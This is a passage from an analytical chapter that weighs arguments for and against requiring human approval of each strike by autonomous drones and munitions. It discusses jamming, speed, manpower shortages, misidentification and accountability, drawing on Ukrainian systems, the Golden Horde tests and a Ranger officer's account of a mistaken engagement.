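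The official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. But "critical" could refer to different decisions. A Golden Horde strike has a human in the loop if the critical decision is approving the mission plan, but not if it is whether to hit a particular vehicle at a particular moment, because nobody looks at the target after launch.

### The case for asking less often

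One argument for fewer requests in flight is speed. Terminal homing, the last stage of a guided weapon's flight, lasts seconds, and the weapons maker BAE Systems rightly argues that human decisions and communication are too slow for it. But homing starts after someone or something has chosen the target. The Golden Horde bombs and the drones in the American exercise could all home in alone on targets that a person had picked. In Ukraine, a National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika, in which a person still identifies each target, had been very effective at stopping massed Russian assaults, some of them perhaps too fast for drones flown one by one. This is one user's opinion, but it suggests that flying the drones was taking up much of the time.

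Speed is a better argument for skipping individual approvals when the target arrives within seconds. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor attacks incoming drones without a separate approval for each, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief. In a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than using a supervised system that fires by preset rules. An operator usually has more time to decide whether to strike a missile launcher on a road.

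Jamming seems a stronger argument against human approval. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 on research by Kateryna Bondar, who found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to around 70–80% because they no longer needed constant manual control and stable communications. These figures describe what happens once a drone is on its way, although people sometimes use figures like them to argue against human approval. An operator could approve the target while the link works and let the drone finish the attack alone. Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, also describes human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage.

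CODE tested the harder case, in which a target appears after the link has gone. No request can get through, so the munitions must either rely on authority given before launch or not strike. Even ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, concedes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is valuable where an enemy blocks communications. Golden Horde avoids the problem by settling the targets in advance, so its bombs need to communicate only with each other.

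Front-line units are also short of people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports on a Ukrainian unit that assigns a whole raid to one operator to save manpower, and The Cipher Brief puts front-line units at 50–60% of their authorized strength. Its essay warns that people will end up approving software's suggestions without real review, and gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video.

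That number is less overwhelming than it looks. At 45 seconds each, judging 12,000 detections takes 150 hours. If the detections arrived evenly, six people each working 40 hours could judge them all in a week and stay under the 70% utilization limit. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 70 people. So the strength of the argument depends on how long a proper judgement takes and how unevenly the detections arrive.

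The crew reductions that Swarmer's users report also seem to come mainly from automating the flying. The officer said that the software cut a crew from nine to three, and Serhii Kupriienko, then the company's chief executive, told the Journal that the drones no longer need a pilot each. An army short of people can therefore automate the piloting first and keep the operators it has for judging targets. This works until the drones find targets faster than those operators can look at them. That probably won't happen with a team of three drones attacking a trench, but it would with a team of 200 munitions.

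### The case for asking each time

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) argues from experience for keeping people in the decision to strike. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long mountain firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

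He argues that software compares patterns and can't judge what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses context to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude, but he objects to their use in close combat on the ground.

But the firefight is an odd example for Ramos's case. A trained person with current information from several sources approved the wrong target, so it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than software. It better supports an argument about the evidence behind a decision, because all the sources agreed and nothing prompted the person to doubt them. Ramos himself writes that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

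That would be a useful feature in an authorization request, which normally presents only the evidence in favour of a strike. The operator could use CODE's option to collect more data to investigate a contradiction. The Golden Horde tests have little bearing on misidentification, because the testers chose what was on the range.

The argument that the scene can change after approval seems stronger, and Fink and Westlake, who sell autonomy, support it. They warn that weak intelligence may be hard to correct once the drones have reached defended airspace and started to lose their links. An old approval can be out of date even for a fixed position such as a trench, because the soldiers in it can surrender or leave. Golden Horde's in-flight update could redirect the bombs if somebody else was watching the target. CODE's supervisor could see the change directly while the link held.

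Software could also request approval again only when something has changed. In the worked example, that would cut the list to about 15% of the targets approved ten minutes earlier. But the software has to detect the change, and a system that can't tell a bus from a launcher won't send a new request when one is needed.

Ramos's other argument is about responsibility. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his. According to Small Wars Journal, drones working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators may be unable to establish whether an attack was lawful. For example, the main public evidence for the reported test near Chasiv Yar is one developer's account.

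However, responsibility doesn't require approval in flight. A Golden Horde planner who signed off on the targets, the rules and the failsafe location would be easy to identify. The Cipher Brief's essay argues that accountability can't rest on an operator's last click under fire, because the people who designed the system and set its priorities influenced that decision. An operator with hundreds of requests to answer could be blamed for a decision that others had left no time to make.

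The essay suggests treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning that operators have stopped checking. The right threshold depends on how many of the software's requests are for real targets. If 36 of 50 requests were for false targets, as estimated earlier, an operator who was right 95% of the time would approve about 30% of all requests, so a rate near 100% would be an obvious warning. If 95% of requests were for real targets, the same operator would approve about 90%, and someone who approved everything would be much harder to spot.
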